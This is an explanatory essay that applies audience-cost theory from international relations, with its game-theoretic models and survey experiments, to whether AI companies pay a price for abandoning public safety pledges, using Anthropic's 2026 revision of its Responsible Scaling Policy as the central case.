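# Audience costs and public AI safety pledges: do companies pay for backing down?

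## What is an audience cost, and why ask about AI companies?

An audience cost is the extra punishment a leader suffers for making a public commitment and then backing down, compared with never having made the commitment. The term comes from international relations, where scholars use it to explain why one government would believe another's threats. If voters would punish a president for backing down, the president has a reason not to, and a foreign government that knows this has a reason to take the threat seriously. AI companies also make public commitments about which systems they will build and under what safeguards. Many of these commitments are voluntary, which raises the question of whether the prospect of a similar punishment gives companies a reason to keep them.

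The standard case in international relations is a president who threatens force and then does nothing. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009) reports a survey that presented American adults with such a case. In the scenario, one country sends its army to take over a neighbour. The US president threatens the invader but does not act when the invasion continues, and the neighbour falls. Respondents were asked whether they approved of the president's conduct.

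Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a comparable case in AI. In September 2023 it released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what the company would do as its models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company confirmed it would no longer keep the commitment to pause, citing increased competition and the lack of effective regulation.

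Both the president and the company backed down, in the sense that they failed to do what they had publicly committed to do. The president broke a commitment by not acting when the time came, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise by rewriting it and publishing the new text. Some people see little difference. The AI commentator Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

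### Measuring the cost as a difference

An audience cost is measured against never having committed, which is the part of the definition people most easily forget. One of the conditions Weeks (2008) sets in *Autocratic Audience Costs* is that people at home must regard backing down after a threat as worse than conceding without having made one. Tomz's survey made this comparison by having half of its 1,127 respondents read about a president who made an empty threat and the other half about a president who stayed out of the conflict from the start.

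- The president stays out, and the neighbour falls: 33 percent disapprove.
- The president makes a threat, does not carry it out, and the neighbour falls: 49 percent disapprove.

The invasion ends the same way in both versions. A third of the respondents disapproved of a president who had promised nothing, so whatever annoyed them (the fall of the neighbour, perhaps, or American inaction) had nothing to do with a broken promise. The audience cost is what remains after subtracting their share:

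audience cost = disapproval after committing and backing down − disapproval after never committing

Here that is 49 − 33 = 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent credible interval of 10 to 22.

The definition allows the difference to be zero or negative. Tomz notes that some scholars expected it to be about zero, because citizens may understand that bluffing can be sensible, or may care only about how a crisis turns out. Others thought a leader might gain by threatening first, because the public could prefer someone who tried before giving way.

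The same subtraction applies to companies. Suppose two AI companies train the same risky model, and only one of them had promised not to. People who think nobody should train such a model will be angry with both, so only the additional anger at the company that had promised counts as an audience cost. Heavy criticism of a company that drops a pledge is therefore weak evidence of an audience cost on its own, because some of the critics would have objected to the company's conduct anyway. We also need to estimate how they would have treated a company that did the same thing but had never promised otherwise. Nobody can observe a version of Anthropic that never published its policy, so the estimate has to come from another source, such as an experiment or a rival company that made no such pledge.

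### Speaker, audience and addressee

The speaker is whoever makes the commitment. The addressee is the party whose beliefs the speaker wants to change, and the audience is the people who can punish the speaker for backing down. When an American president threatens an invader, the invading government is the addressee and American voters are the audience. In everyday English the invader would also be part of the audience, but this theory uses the word only for those who can punish the speaker.

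An audience can have that power without having a vote. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which gave the concept its name, lists historical audiences ranging from kings and rival ministers to Senate committees, politburos and the newspaper-reading public. Weeks infers that a group is an audience if it can punish the leader, and she argues that the elites around many autocrats can. In 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev from office. They could plan it because Khrushchev did not control the secret police and so never learned of the plot. Stalin did control the secret police, and officials who might have wanted him gone could not safely say so to one another. The two cases differ in whether officials were able to punish the leader, whatever their reason for doing so.

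In Weeks's account, audience costs require two things besides an audience that dislikes backing down. First, the audience's members must have both the means and the incentive to act together, since one person who moves against the leader alone achieves little and may suffer for it. They have less incentive when their own positions depend on the leader, because they would lose those positions if he fell. Second, outsiders must be able to see that punishment is possible. If the target of a threat cannot tell that the audience is ready to punish the leader, that readiness does not make the threat more credible, even if the leader privately fears it.

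Applying these roles to an AI company takes some care. A company might address a pledge to pause to its competitors, hoping that they will hold back too, or to a government, hoping that officials will trust it. The possible audiences include users, staff, investors and officials. In the military example, the voters and the invader are separate groups with opposed interests, but a government can be both the party that an AI company wants to reassure and the party best placed to punish it.

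### Tying hands, sinking costs and cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by abandoning it. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) explains that cheap talk is common in bargaining over a price. A buyer gains from convincing the seller that an offer is his last, whether or not it is, so the seller has little reason to believe him.

Cheap talk can still inform the listener under some conditions. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces the modern analysis to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that communication can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. Friends arranging where to meet have no motive to mislead each other, but rival governments in a crisis often do. Companies competing for the same customers may too, since each would benefit if the others slowed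 down.

A speaker whose interests clash with the listener's therefore needs to attach a cost to what he says. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A leader can tie his hands by creating audience costs that he will suffer later if he does not follow through, or he can sink costs by incurring them in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. Slantchev, another theorist of coercion, writes that actors bear sunk costs regardless of the outcome, but bear the other kind only if they fail to carry out a threat or promise. He adds that real military moves do both at once, so the two are harder to separate in a crisis than in theory.

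An AI company sinks a cost when it spends money on security or on testing its models for dangerous abilities. The money is gone whether the company later behaves well or badly. A public promise to pause, by contrast, costs very little to announce. It ties the company's hands if people stand ready to punish a retreat, and is cheap talk if nobody does. The wording can be identical in both cases, so the question about AI companies is largely about their audiences.

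### From nuclear threats to other promises

People found ways to bind themselves to their promises long before anyone had a theory of it. Reiter mentions that the Greek city-states swore oaths to each other and exchanged hostages when oaths seemed too weak during the Peloponnesian Wars. The modern theory grew out of a Cold War problem. In 1954, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Carrying out that threat would have invited Soviet retaliation against the United States, so an enemy could reasonably suspect that Washington would abandon the ally instead.

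The economist Thomas Schelling treated this as a bargaining problem in a 1956 article and then in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A state could make such a threat believable by leaving itself as little discretion as possible, so that backing out became impossible or very damaging. He described several ways to do this, such as stationing a small force abroad whose deaths would make it hard to stay out of a war, or signing a treaty or making a public statement that put the state's reputation at stake.

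Fearon's 1994 article made the domestic audience central to a formal model of crises. Leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the cost of backing down rises as the public confrontation continues. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, a claim Weeks later disputed.

Scholars soon applied the idea beyond military threats. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) drew on a literature that already included work on trade agreements, economic sanctions and monetary commitments. Reiter lists fixed exchange rates, international lending, balanced-budget laws and alliance treaties among the subjects that scholars have analysed as cases of tying hands. Alliance treaties do this by giving a state's partners and rivals grounds to expect it to fight. The most useful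 extension for AI is in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, which argues that if the public punishes inconsistency, it should punish a leader who promises to stay out of something and then goes in, just as it punishes one who threatens to act and then does not. A pledge to pause is this kind of promise, since the company backs down by going ahead.

Reiter doubts that states tie their hands much at all. Fearon's 1997 model implies that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands raises the risk of war. Reiter answers that governments fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they leave themselves a way out. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough to let a signatory stay out of an ally's war without violating the treaty. He limits the argument to commitments to go to war and allows that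 people weigh credibility against flexibility differently elsewhere. Still, it is a good reason to read the wording of a company's pledge before asking what consequences the company faced for dropping it, since a pledge with broad enough exceptions may never have been binding.

### What an AI safety pledge is

A safety pledge is a public statement by an AI company or its leader that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety. Companies make pledges at international summits, where several may endorse the same text in front of governments, in their own announcements, and in most detail in their safety frameworks. Executives also make them in testimony to legislators and in essays under their own names. Testimony and essays are often borderline cases, because an executive who says that governments ought to regulate AI is expressing an opinion without promising that the company will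 support the regulation when it comes.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and matched each with the protections needed to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. It also promised procedural steps, such as appointing an officer responsible for the policy. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a different structure. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

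Companies write these documents themselves and can revise them. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when announcing the third version, and had issued three further updates by the end of May 2026. Frequent revision makes backing down harder to identify, since a company may tighten one promise and loosen another in the same update. The frameworks can still have effects that don't depend on an audience enforcing them. GovAI notes that they have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

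Zvi reports that after Anthropic's revision, some observers concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worth nothing. That conclusion conflates two questions. The first is whether audiences treat a company that backs down worse than they would have treated one that never made the pledge. The second is whether their reaction is large enough to change what the company does.

Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, raises the second question about presidents. The fact that a leader loses support by backing down does not show whether his threat was credible, because fighting a war also loses support. If he would lose more support by fighting than by retreating, he may still prefer to retreat, and his opponent can work this out. A company faces a similar choice. Suppose that keeping a promise to pause would cost it $5 billion in lost sales, and that breaking the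 promise would cost it $1 billion in departing customers and staff, beyond what it would have lost had it never promised. A careful study might well detect that $1 billion audience cost, but a company that weighed only the money would still break the promise.

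## How can the prospect of punishment make a commitment believable?

The prospect of punishment can make a commitment believable in two ways. It gives people who make a commitment a reason to keep it, and it discourages people who don't intend to keep a commitment from making one. Game theorists have analyzed both effects for threats between states, mostly by building on Fearon's 1994 model. An AI company that pledges restraint is in a different position from a president who threatens war, but much of the same reasoning applies.

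### Fearon's model of a crisis

Two states want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment, each can attack, back down or escalate, which means holding out a little longer in public. If either attacks, there is a war. If one backs down, it suffers an audience cost and the other takes the prize. The audience cost grows for as long as the public confrontation lasts. Each leader knows how bad a war would be for their own side but can only estimate how bad it would be for the other.

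*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) solves the simplest case, in which nobody is uncertain about anything. Suppose, for example, that each state would lose 60 in a war, and that the audience cost rises by 10 a day for state A and by 5 a day for state B. After six days A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, so from then on it will not back down. B reaches the same point only after twelve days. B knows from the first day that A will outlast it and that waiting would only add to its own audience cost, so it gives up at once. A wins the prize without a war because it would soon lose too much by retreating.

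Real leaders do not know each other's costs of war this precisely, and a leader who dreads war can hope to pass for one who does not. In the equilibrium of Fearon's model, leaders with very high costs of war back down as the crisis escalates and audience costs rise, while those whose cost of war is below the eventual audience cost never back down. A rival can therefore infer that a state still holding out late in a crisis is more likely to be willing to fight.

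Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down in a crisis. He also concluded that, once a crisis has begun, publicly known differences in military strength have no direct effect on which side backs down.

### A worked example

A shorter game, similar to the one Tomz uses to introduce his surveys, shows where the credibility comes from. A leader can stay silent or threaten a rival with war unless it gives up a prize. The rival then yields or resists, and if it resists, the leader has to fight or back down. Winning the prize without a fight is worth 100 to the leader, and conceding it in silence is worth 0. War is worth between −100 and 50 to him, with every value equally likely, and only he knows the actual value.

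If the audience doesn't punish backing down, a leader who meets resistance fights only when war is worth more than 0. The values from 0 to 50 make up a third of the range, so he fights in 33 percent of cases. If the audience imposes a punishment of 40 for backing down, he fights whenever war is worth more than −40. The values from −40 to 50 make up 60 percent of the range, so he fights in an additional 27 percent of cases. In those cases, he would have preferred conceding to fighting if he had made no threat. Once he has made one, he prefers war to the punishment, so the threat commits him to fighting.

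Whether the rival believes the leader depends on what the rival stands to lose. If, compared with yielding, a rival would gain 100 by keeping the prize and lose 100 in a war, it should resist only if the leader is more likely than not to back down.

- Without an audience cost, any leader can threaten for free, and two thirds of them would back down. The rival resists, and the threat is cheap talk.
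- With an audience cost of 40, only 40 percent would back down even if every leader made the threat. The rival does better by yielding.

That 40 percent are bluffers, since they would back down if the rival resisted. A bluffer gains 100 if the rival yields and loses 40 if it does not. If *p* is the chance that the rival yields, bluffing beats silence when

100*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must exceed 40/140, or about 29 percent. The rival in this example always yields, so every bluffer makes the threat and gets away with it.

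A rival that would lose only 50 in a war has more reason to resist, and should do so if more than a third of threats are bluffs. In equilibrium, a quarter of those who would have bluffed now stay silent, which lowers the share of bluffs to a third, and the rival yields 29 percent of the time. So an audience cost can make threats more believable without ending bluffing, as long as it keeps bluffs rare enough that the rival can't expect to gain by resisting.

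### Why would an audience punish a bluff?

These models assume the punishment without explaining it, which is a weakness. If bluffing is sometimes a leader's best move, voters who want him to do well might forgive a failed bluff, and removing him would not undo the failure. A theory of audience costs therefore needs to explain why people who care about the future would punish a leader for something in the past.

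*International Crises and Domestic Politics* (Smith 1998) argues that voters punish broken promises because they are a sign of incompetence. A leader's ability affects how a crisis turns out, so voters treat the outcome as evidence of his ability. Tough declarations deter enemies and improve a leader's standing at home, which tempts all leaders to make them. In the model's equilibrium, however, only the least competent leaders make promises that turn out to be false. Voters who see a broken promise therefore conclude that they have a poor leader and become less likely to re-elect him. This holds even if voters don't care about honesty for its own sake and only want to choose a better leader next time.

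In the model in *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith, 2002), other states believe a country's diplomatic statements only as long as the country or its leader has an unbroken record of honesty. Leaders therefore keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises. If the bad record belongs to the leader personally, voters would also have a practical reason to replace him, because his successor could start with a clean one.

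Voters can act on either reason only if they find out enough to judge what happened. They may learn little from politicians' arguments, because a leader will defend his policy, and his opponents may attack it, whether it was good or bad. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, concludes that politicians' statements can produce audience costs only in mixed regimes, not in democracies or autocracies, and only under fairly restrictive conditions. In a democracy, the news media can supply the missing information, even if their reports are noisy and possibly biased, but this depends on how well institutions protect them from political manipulation.

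These reasons may not apply to companies. Customers who depend on a company's assurances might well trust later ones less after it breaks a pledge, as Guisinger and Smith's model would imply. The argument about competence is harder to apply, because an investor who sees managers drop an expensive promise may decide that they are good at their jobs. Slantchev's problem is also worse for AI companies, because outsiders see little of what happens inside them and competitors have a motive to criticise them whatever they do.

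### When a higher audience cost does harm

Leaders can hurt themselves by tying their own hands. In the worked example, a leader who values war at −30 may make a threat in the hope of an easy win, meet resistance, and end up in a war he would rather have avoided. In Fearon's model, a state still does better on average if it is more sensitive to audience costs. Özyurt shows that this result depends on how the model treats stubborn leaders.

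He adds a chance, *z*, that a leader will never back down, whatever the consequences, perhaps because the leader is convinced that domestic politicians would not ratify a concession. Other leaders can imitate a stubborn one, and the longer they hold out, the more convincing the imitation becomes.

Now let A's audience cost rise faster than B's. Delay is more expensive for A, so A will keep waiting only if there is a good chance that B is about to give up. In equilibrium B therefore gives up at a faster rate than A does. As a result, a B that has still not given up comes to look stubborn sooner than an A that has held out equally long. If the confrontation can last long enough, A becomes convinced first and concedes. It may not last that long, because A may first reach the point at which it would rather attack than retreat. Özyurt proves that the more sensitive state has the advantage exactly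 when

*v* / *w* > *z* / (1 − *z*)

where *v* is the value of the prize and *w* is the cost of war. With a 20 percent chance that a leader is stubborn, the right-hand side is 0.25. If the prize is worth as much as a war would cost, the left-hand side is 1 and A's sensitivity helps it. If the prize is worth only a fifth of the cost of a war, the left-hand side is 0.2 and the same sensitivity puts A at a disadvantage.

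The harm comes from how fast the cost rises. Özyurt finds that a state whose audience cost is higher by a fixed amount, but rises no faster than its rival's, always has the advantage. He thinks this result may help explain why leaders make explicit threats in some crises and stay vague in others, although his few historical cases only illustrate the idea.

### From states to AI companies

An early attempt to apply this literature to AI was CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote in 2023 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The paper advised policymakers on how to reveal their own intentions about AI and judge other people's. It covered tying hands, with promises to test and evaluate AI models as an example, and sunk costs, such as heavy investment in testing facilities. It also covered two other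 kinds of costly signal:

- **Instalment costs:** accepting payments that will fall due later, such as the cost of sustained verification of AI systems.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that may pay back over time, such as research on more interpretable models.

One of the paper's three case studies looked at how companies develop and release large language models. Anthropic held back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the case study treated that decision as an instalment cost.

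CSET defined a costly signal as a statement or action that exposes the sender to political, reputational or monetary penalties if it backs down. It warned that commercial actors may think about these penalties differently from governments. The definition doesn't specify how large the penalties must be, although much depends on their size.

Suppose a company can gain 1, perhaps through goodwill, from pledging not to train a certain kind of model. Training the model would gain it 8, but if it breaks the pledge and people notice, it loses 5. The company is insincere, meaning it plans to train the model as soon as it gets the chance. At that point, the payoffs are as follows.

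| What the company does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Makes no pledge and trains the model | 8 |
| Pledges, trains the model, and nobody notices | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Pledges, trains the model, and people notice | 1 + 8 − 5 = 4 |
| Pledges and keeps the pledge | 1 |

The insincere company expects to gain 8 from the model with or without a pledge, so its decision to pledge depends only on the benefit of 1 and the risk of losing 5. If *q* is the chance that events test the pledge and people notice the breach, the company does better to pledge when 1 − 5*q* is positive, or when *q* is below 20 percent. Above 20 percent, it does better to say nothing. Only companies that expect to hold back would then pledge, so outsiders would learn from a pledge that the company expects to hold back.

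Once the company has pledged and the opportunity arrives, breaking the pledge gains it 8 and brings a penalty of at most 5, so the company breaks it even if people are certain to notice. The penalty would have to exceed 8 to change that decision, or 16 if there were only an even chance that anyone would notice. A penalty of 5 can therefore discourage insincere pledges but still be too small to enforce the pledges that companies do make.

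An audience cost can hold a company to a sincere pledge when circumstances change moderately. Suppose a company makes its pledge when training the model would gain it only 0.5, and competition later raises the gain to 4. If people are sure to notice a breach, an audience cost of 5 is still enough to make the company keep its word, but it would not be enough if the gain rose to 8. Anthropic cited increased competition when it withdrew its pause pledge in 2026. That would fit a company that pledged sincerely and later had too much to gain from breaking the pledge, but an insincere company could give the same explanation.

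In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address the same problem on a larger scale, asking whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise would be credible only if the penalty for breaking it were greater than what even an aggressive American government could hope to gain. Otherwise, such a government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage, and then break the promise. Patell and Guest judge that audience costs alone are probably too small to make the promise credible.

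They add that the punishment may shrink as the prize grows, because a dominant state depends less on the countries that might punish it. Similarly, if a company's models were far ahead of everyone else's, disappointed customers might have no better alternative.

### Where the comparison with threats breaks down

A leader whose threat works never has to carry it out. The rival yields, and the leader gets what they demanded without having to choose between war and retreat. But a company that promises restraint has to keep holding back even when everyone believes the promise, and it loses sales for as long as the promise lasts. Being believed may even increase the temptation to cheat, because if competitors trust a company's pause pledge and slow down themselves, the company can get further ahead by breaking it.

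This difference also makes sunk costs a weaker sign of good faith. A state that pays to mobilise its troops may show that it cares more about the dispute than a bluffer would. But Patell and Guest argue that when the message is restraint, an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, so it will pay at least as much to earn that trust. By the same logic, early spending on safety research might not distinguish a company that will stop when it should from one that wants regulators to leave it alone, though the spending can still make the models safer.

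A company's audience may also benefit when it backs down from a promise to pause, because users may want the product it then builds and investors may profit from it. In Tomz's scenario, by contrast, the president backs down by doing nothing while an invader wins. Patell and Guest raise the same doubt about states. They think it unclear whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. However, they also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, so people seem to disapprove of broken assurances as well as empty threats.

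A government can be both the party a safety pledge is meant to convince and the party that would punish the company for breaking it. The official deciding whether to trust the pledge then knows better than any outsider how willing he is to punish a breach. But if he trusts the pledge and delays regulation because of it, he may have fewer ways to punish the company for backing down.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell when a safety pledge requires a company to act. Everybody can see whether an invader has withdrawn and whether the president has sent troops. A promise to pause typically takes effect when a company's own tests find a dangerous capability and its own staff judge the safeguards inadequate. If outsiders never learn that this has happened, they cannot notice a breach. In the example above, that lowers *q* towards the range in which insincere companies are willing to pledge. The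 company may also rewrite its policy before the pledge would require it to pause.

Finally, a pledge may sit in a policy document for years without any confrontation to raise the audience costs of abandoning it. Özyurt suggests that these costs rise during a crisis because a leader who holds out convinces more people of his resolve, and so has more to lose by giving in. A company could likewise give itself more to lose by repeating its pledge to recruits and customers, but people may forget a pledge it seldom mentions.

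The company may also change. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. The standard models assume that a state's preferences stay fixed, but in practice new people take over and existing ones change their minds. A competitor that wants to rely on a safety pledge therefore has to guess who will be running the company when the pledge comes due and what they will want.

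## Do people disapprove of leaders who back down?

People do disapprove of leaders who back down, at least in surveys. In experiments in the United States and six other democracies, people have judged a leader who makes a threat and backs down more harshly than one who never made a threat. Researchers rely on surveys because historical cases don't reliably show how people would react. Tomz explains that if leaders fear a backlash at home, they will avoid backing down when it would be worst, so the retreats that people would punish most seldom happen.

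Suppose ten leaders have each made a threat. Five would lose 30 points of public approval by backing down, and the other five would lose only 2. If the leaders know this, perhaps only the second five back down. A historian who studies those five will find an average loss of 2 points, although the average would have been 16 if all ten had backed down. This selection effect hides audience costs where they influence leaders most. A list of AI companies that dropped their pledges could mislead in the same way, because the companies that expected serious trouble from dropping theirs may have kept them.

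Tomz avoided the problem by making up a crisis and choosing at random which of two versions each person read. No real leader decides whether to back down, so leaders' caution can't distort the result. Random assignment also makes the two groups similar on average in age, party and views on war. If one group disapproves much more than the other, the likely cause is the difference between the versions.

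### Tomz's experiment

Tomz ran the survey in 2004 and published the results in 2007. Disapproval was 16 points higher after an empty threat. Tomz randomly varied the background, including the invader's military strength, motives and political regime, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and the economy. This kept any one detail from driving the result.

Tomz found that people disapproved no more of a president who displayed troops before backing down than of one who had only made a verbal threat. They disapproved more when the president backed down after fighting had begun. Part of that increase may be a reaction to the fighting itself, since American troops do not fight in the comparison version, where the president stays out.

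The audience cost also varied with the circumstances of the crisis, such as power and interests. These can change the audience cost by affecting how people judge the president who backs down, the one who stays out, or both.

Tomz found audience costs throughout the population, but they were larger among politically active people, who have the most influence over government policy. The 16-point average therefore understates the political importance of audience costs.

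Tomz's preliminary evidence suggested that people react this way because they care about the international reputation of their country or its leader. They may also simply want a leader's actions to match his words. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this explanation in *Backing Out or Backing In?* by varying what the president promised.

### Vague and specific threats

In Fearon's model, leaders can raise their own audience costs step by step during a crisis. Tomz's result for displays of troops suggests that, contrary to the model, a president who has made a threat can't raise those costs further until the fighting starts. In the 2011 study mentioned earlier, Trager and Lynn Vavreck looked at whether a president could raise them with words instead.

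Their first experiment was part of a national survey in late 2006 and had 10,400 participants. Some read about a president who said the United States would not tolerate an invasion, and others read about one who committed the US military to protecting the smaller country. In both cases the invasion went ahead and the president did nothing.

| What the president does | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
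| Stays out | 40% | 25% |
| Makes a vague threat and backs down | 25% | 46% |
| Makes a specific threat and backs down | 16% | 61% |

A president who mentioned the military met more disapproval for backing down than one who made a vaguer threat. If the audiences of AI companies react the same way, a company that promises to stop training at a defined level of risk would face more disapproval for breaking its promise than one that promises to be careful. A vague pledge would be easier to abandon, so competitors and governments would have less reason to believe it.

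The size of the audience cost also depends on how researchers measure it. For the specific threat, it is 24 points measured as lost approval but 36 points measured as added disapproval. The figures differ because respondents could also say they neither approved nor disapproved, and fewer chose that answer when the president backed down. It is therefore risky to compare audience costs across surveys that offer different answer options.

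Trager and Vavreck also tested whether a president could avoid the audience cost by explaining his decision to back down. In one version, he said that using force was not in the country's interests at the time and that he would use diplomacy to get the invader to withdraw. The explanation did not reduce the audience cost.

### Is backing down worse than going to war?

Tomz's survey compared backing down with staying out, so it could not show whether a president would lose more support by fighting. In October 2008, Trager and Vavreck ran a second experiment, with 2,500 people, that covered every way the crisis could end.

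In two of the stories, the president makes a specific threat and goes to war when the invasion happens anyway. The war lasts a year and kills more than 4,000 American troops. In one version they drive the invader out, and in the other they fail. Approval of the president was as follows:

- **Wins the war:** 55 percent
- **Loses the war:** 40 percent
- **Stays out from the start:** 35 percent
- **Makes the threat and backs down:** 24 percent

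Approval was highest when the invader gave in to the threat, although the difference from winning a war was not statistically significant.

Once a president has made a specific threat, he gets higher approval by fighting and losing than by backing down. The difference is 16 points, and the 95 percent intervals (33 to 47 percent for fighting and losing, 17 to 30 percent for backing down) do not overlap. A rival who believed that the president cared only about approval would have good reason to take the threat seriously. A real president presumably also cares about the 4,000 deaths, so the result shows which way public opinion would push him but not what he would do.

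The push was stronger for some presidents than for others. Trager and Vavreck found that Americans disliked an empty threat whichever party the president belonged to, but party affected how they judged a war. After a defeat, 53 percent disapproved of a Republican president, compared with 34 percent for a Democrat. Trager and Vavreck suggest that voters see Republicans as readier to use force, so they suspect that a Republican who loses a war was too eager to start it, but assume that a Democrat had a good reason.

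The design of this experiment is still useful for studying company pledges, even though keeping a promise to pause is nothing like going to war. To judge whether an audience cost could hold a company to its pledge, researchers would need to measure how people react both when the company keeps the pledge and when it breaks it. Some users and investors might object more to a long pause than to a broken promise.

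### Does the result hold in other countries?

The most extensive recent test is *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues, 2024), which repeated four well-known international relations (IR) experiments in seven democracies. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick favourable results afterwards. For audience costs, they adapted a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, in which respondents rate a leader on a seven-point scale. The comparison between a leader who backs down and one who never makes a threat involved 14,183 people.

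Approval was lower after an empty threat in all seven countries, and each difference was statistically significant. The supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* gives the size of the drop:

| Country | Drop in approval (points on a seven-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Germany | 0.91 |
| Brazil | 0.87 |
| Israel | 0.75 |
| Japan | 0.65 |
| United States | 0.64 |
| Nigeria | 0.52 |
| India | 0.29 |
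| All seven together | 0.66 |

The combined drop is about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An empty threat noticeably lowers opinion of a leader, but many people who read about one still rate the leader higher than many who read about a leader who stayed out.

Bassan-Nygate and colleagues report high levels of generalizability across their four experiments. For audience costs, that conclusion is safer for the direction of the effect than for its size. The drop in Germany was three times as large as the drop in India. The original American experiment, which had only 451 people in this comparison, found a drop of 1.36 points, more than twice the new American figure. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The replication left out the president's party, which the original had specified, but the results can't show whether that caused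 the gap. The newer, larger study is probably the better guide to how much a leader would lose.

Most of these stories are deliberately bare. Tomz calls the invader just "a country". Researchers often assume that adding detail makes an experiment harder to control and its results harder to generalise. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) question that assumption in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* and point out that researchers have had little systematic evidence to guide them. We might therefore learn less about real crises from a bare story than from a detailed one, or we might learn just as much.

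Whether people disapprove of backing down can depend heavily on the subject of the dispute. *Trade Rage* describes a survey experiment about a country with which the United States has a trade deficit. In different versions, the president leaves trade policy alone, threatens tariffs and backs down, or threatens tariffs and imposes them. Americans disapproved of the threat but generally supported the decision to back down. The analysis, which included answers in respondents' own words, suggests that people did not want to pay the higher prices that tariffs would bring.

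This is a serious problem for applying Tomz's result to AI companies. An American who reads that the president abandoned another country gains nothing obvious from the retreat, whereas a shopper gains when a tariff is cancelled. Users of an AI company's products may, like the shopper, benefit when the company backs down.

### Do leaders expect to be punished?

An audience cost can deter a leader from backing down only if the leader expects it. To find out what politicians expect, Tomz and three Stanford students interviewed members of the British House of Commons in the summer of 2006. They invited all 646 members, and 75 agreed to take part. The volunteers were similar to the whole House in party and experience, but a larger share were interested in foreign affairs.

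Forty-seven of the MPs took part in an experiment that used nearly the same story as the American survey, with a British prime minister in place of the president. Among MPs who heard about an empty threat, 59 percent expected most British voters to disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who heard that the prime minister had stayed out. The difference is 44 points, but the sample was so small that the 95 percent interval runs from 19 to 66.

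Comparing this figure with the 16 points from the American survey doesn't show that politicians exaggerate the danger. The MPs were predicting whether a majority would disapprove, so an MP who expected 51 percent disapproval would have given the same answer as one who expected 90 percent. The interviews are good evidence that many politicians expect some audience cost, but we can learn little from them about how large politicians think it is.

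The team also asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down from a military threat. Forty-six percent chose the democratic leader, 32 percent chose the dictator and 22 percent saw no difference. Some MPs argued that a dictator cannot share the blame with other politicians and relies more on looking strong. These answers fit Weeks's argument that autocrats can face audience costs too.

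### What the surveys leave out

Researchers like survey experiments because they are good at showing what causes what. In an article for the website Political Violence at a Glance, Kreps and Roblin describe this as the experiments' main advantage over data from real events, which selection effects often distort. But a respondent's situation is very different from a voter's.

The biggest difference is that respondents always know about the retreat, because they have just read that the president made a threat and then did nothing. Trager and Vavreck, following Tomz, kept the facts in a list at the top of each page of questions so that nobody would forget them. This is a sensible way to measure how informed people judge a leader, but it doesn't measure how many people would be informed. If only a quarter of the public heard about an empty threat, and they reacted as Tomz's respondents did, the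 16-point audience cost would fall to 4 points across the whole population. If an AI company quietly edited a long policy document, far less than a quarter of the public could notice.

Respondents also read one undisputed account of what happened. In a real crisis, the president's allies would say that he had been prudent or had never made a firm commitment, and his opponents would say that he had humiliated the country. Trager and Vavreck accept that the way parties and the media present events probably gives presidents less precise control over audience costs than their experiment suggests. Their finding that an explanation did not help has the same limitation, because respondents read the explanation once and heard nobody else repeat it.

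Survey respondents also give their opinion within minutes of the story, while an election may be years away. A voter who was angry about an empty threat may have forgotten it by then, or may care more about the economy. The surveys don't track opinions over time, so they can't show how quickly the disapproval fades.

Finally, respondents give up nothing by ticking a box marked "disapprove". The questions concern how the president handled one crisis, and someone can dislike that and still vote for him. Likewise, an AI company loses no money from an unhappy customer until that customer cancels a subscription.

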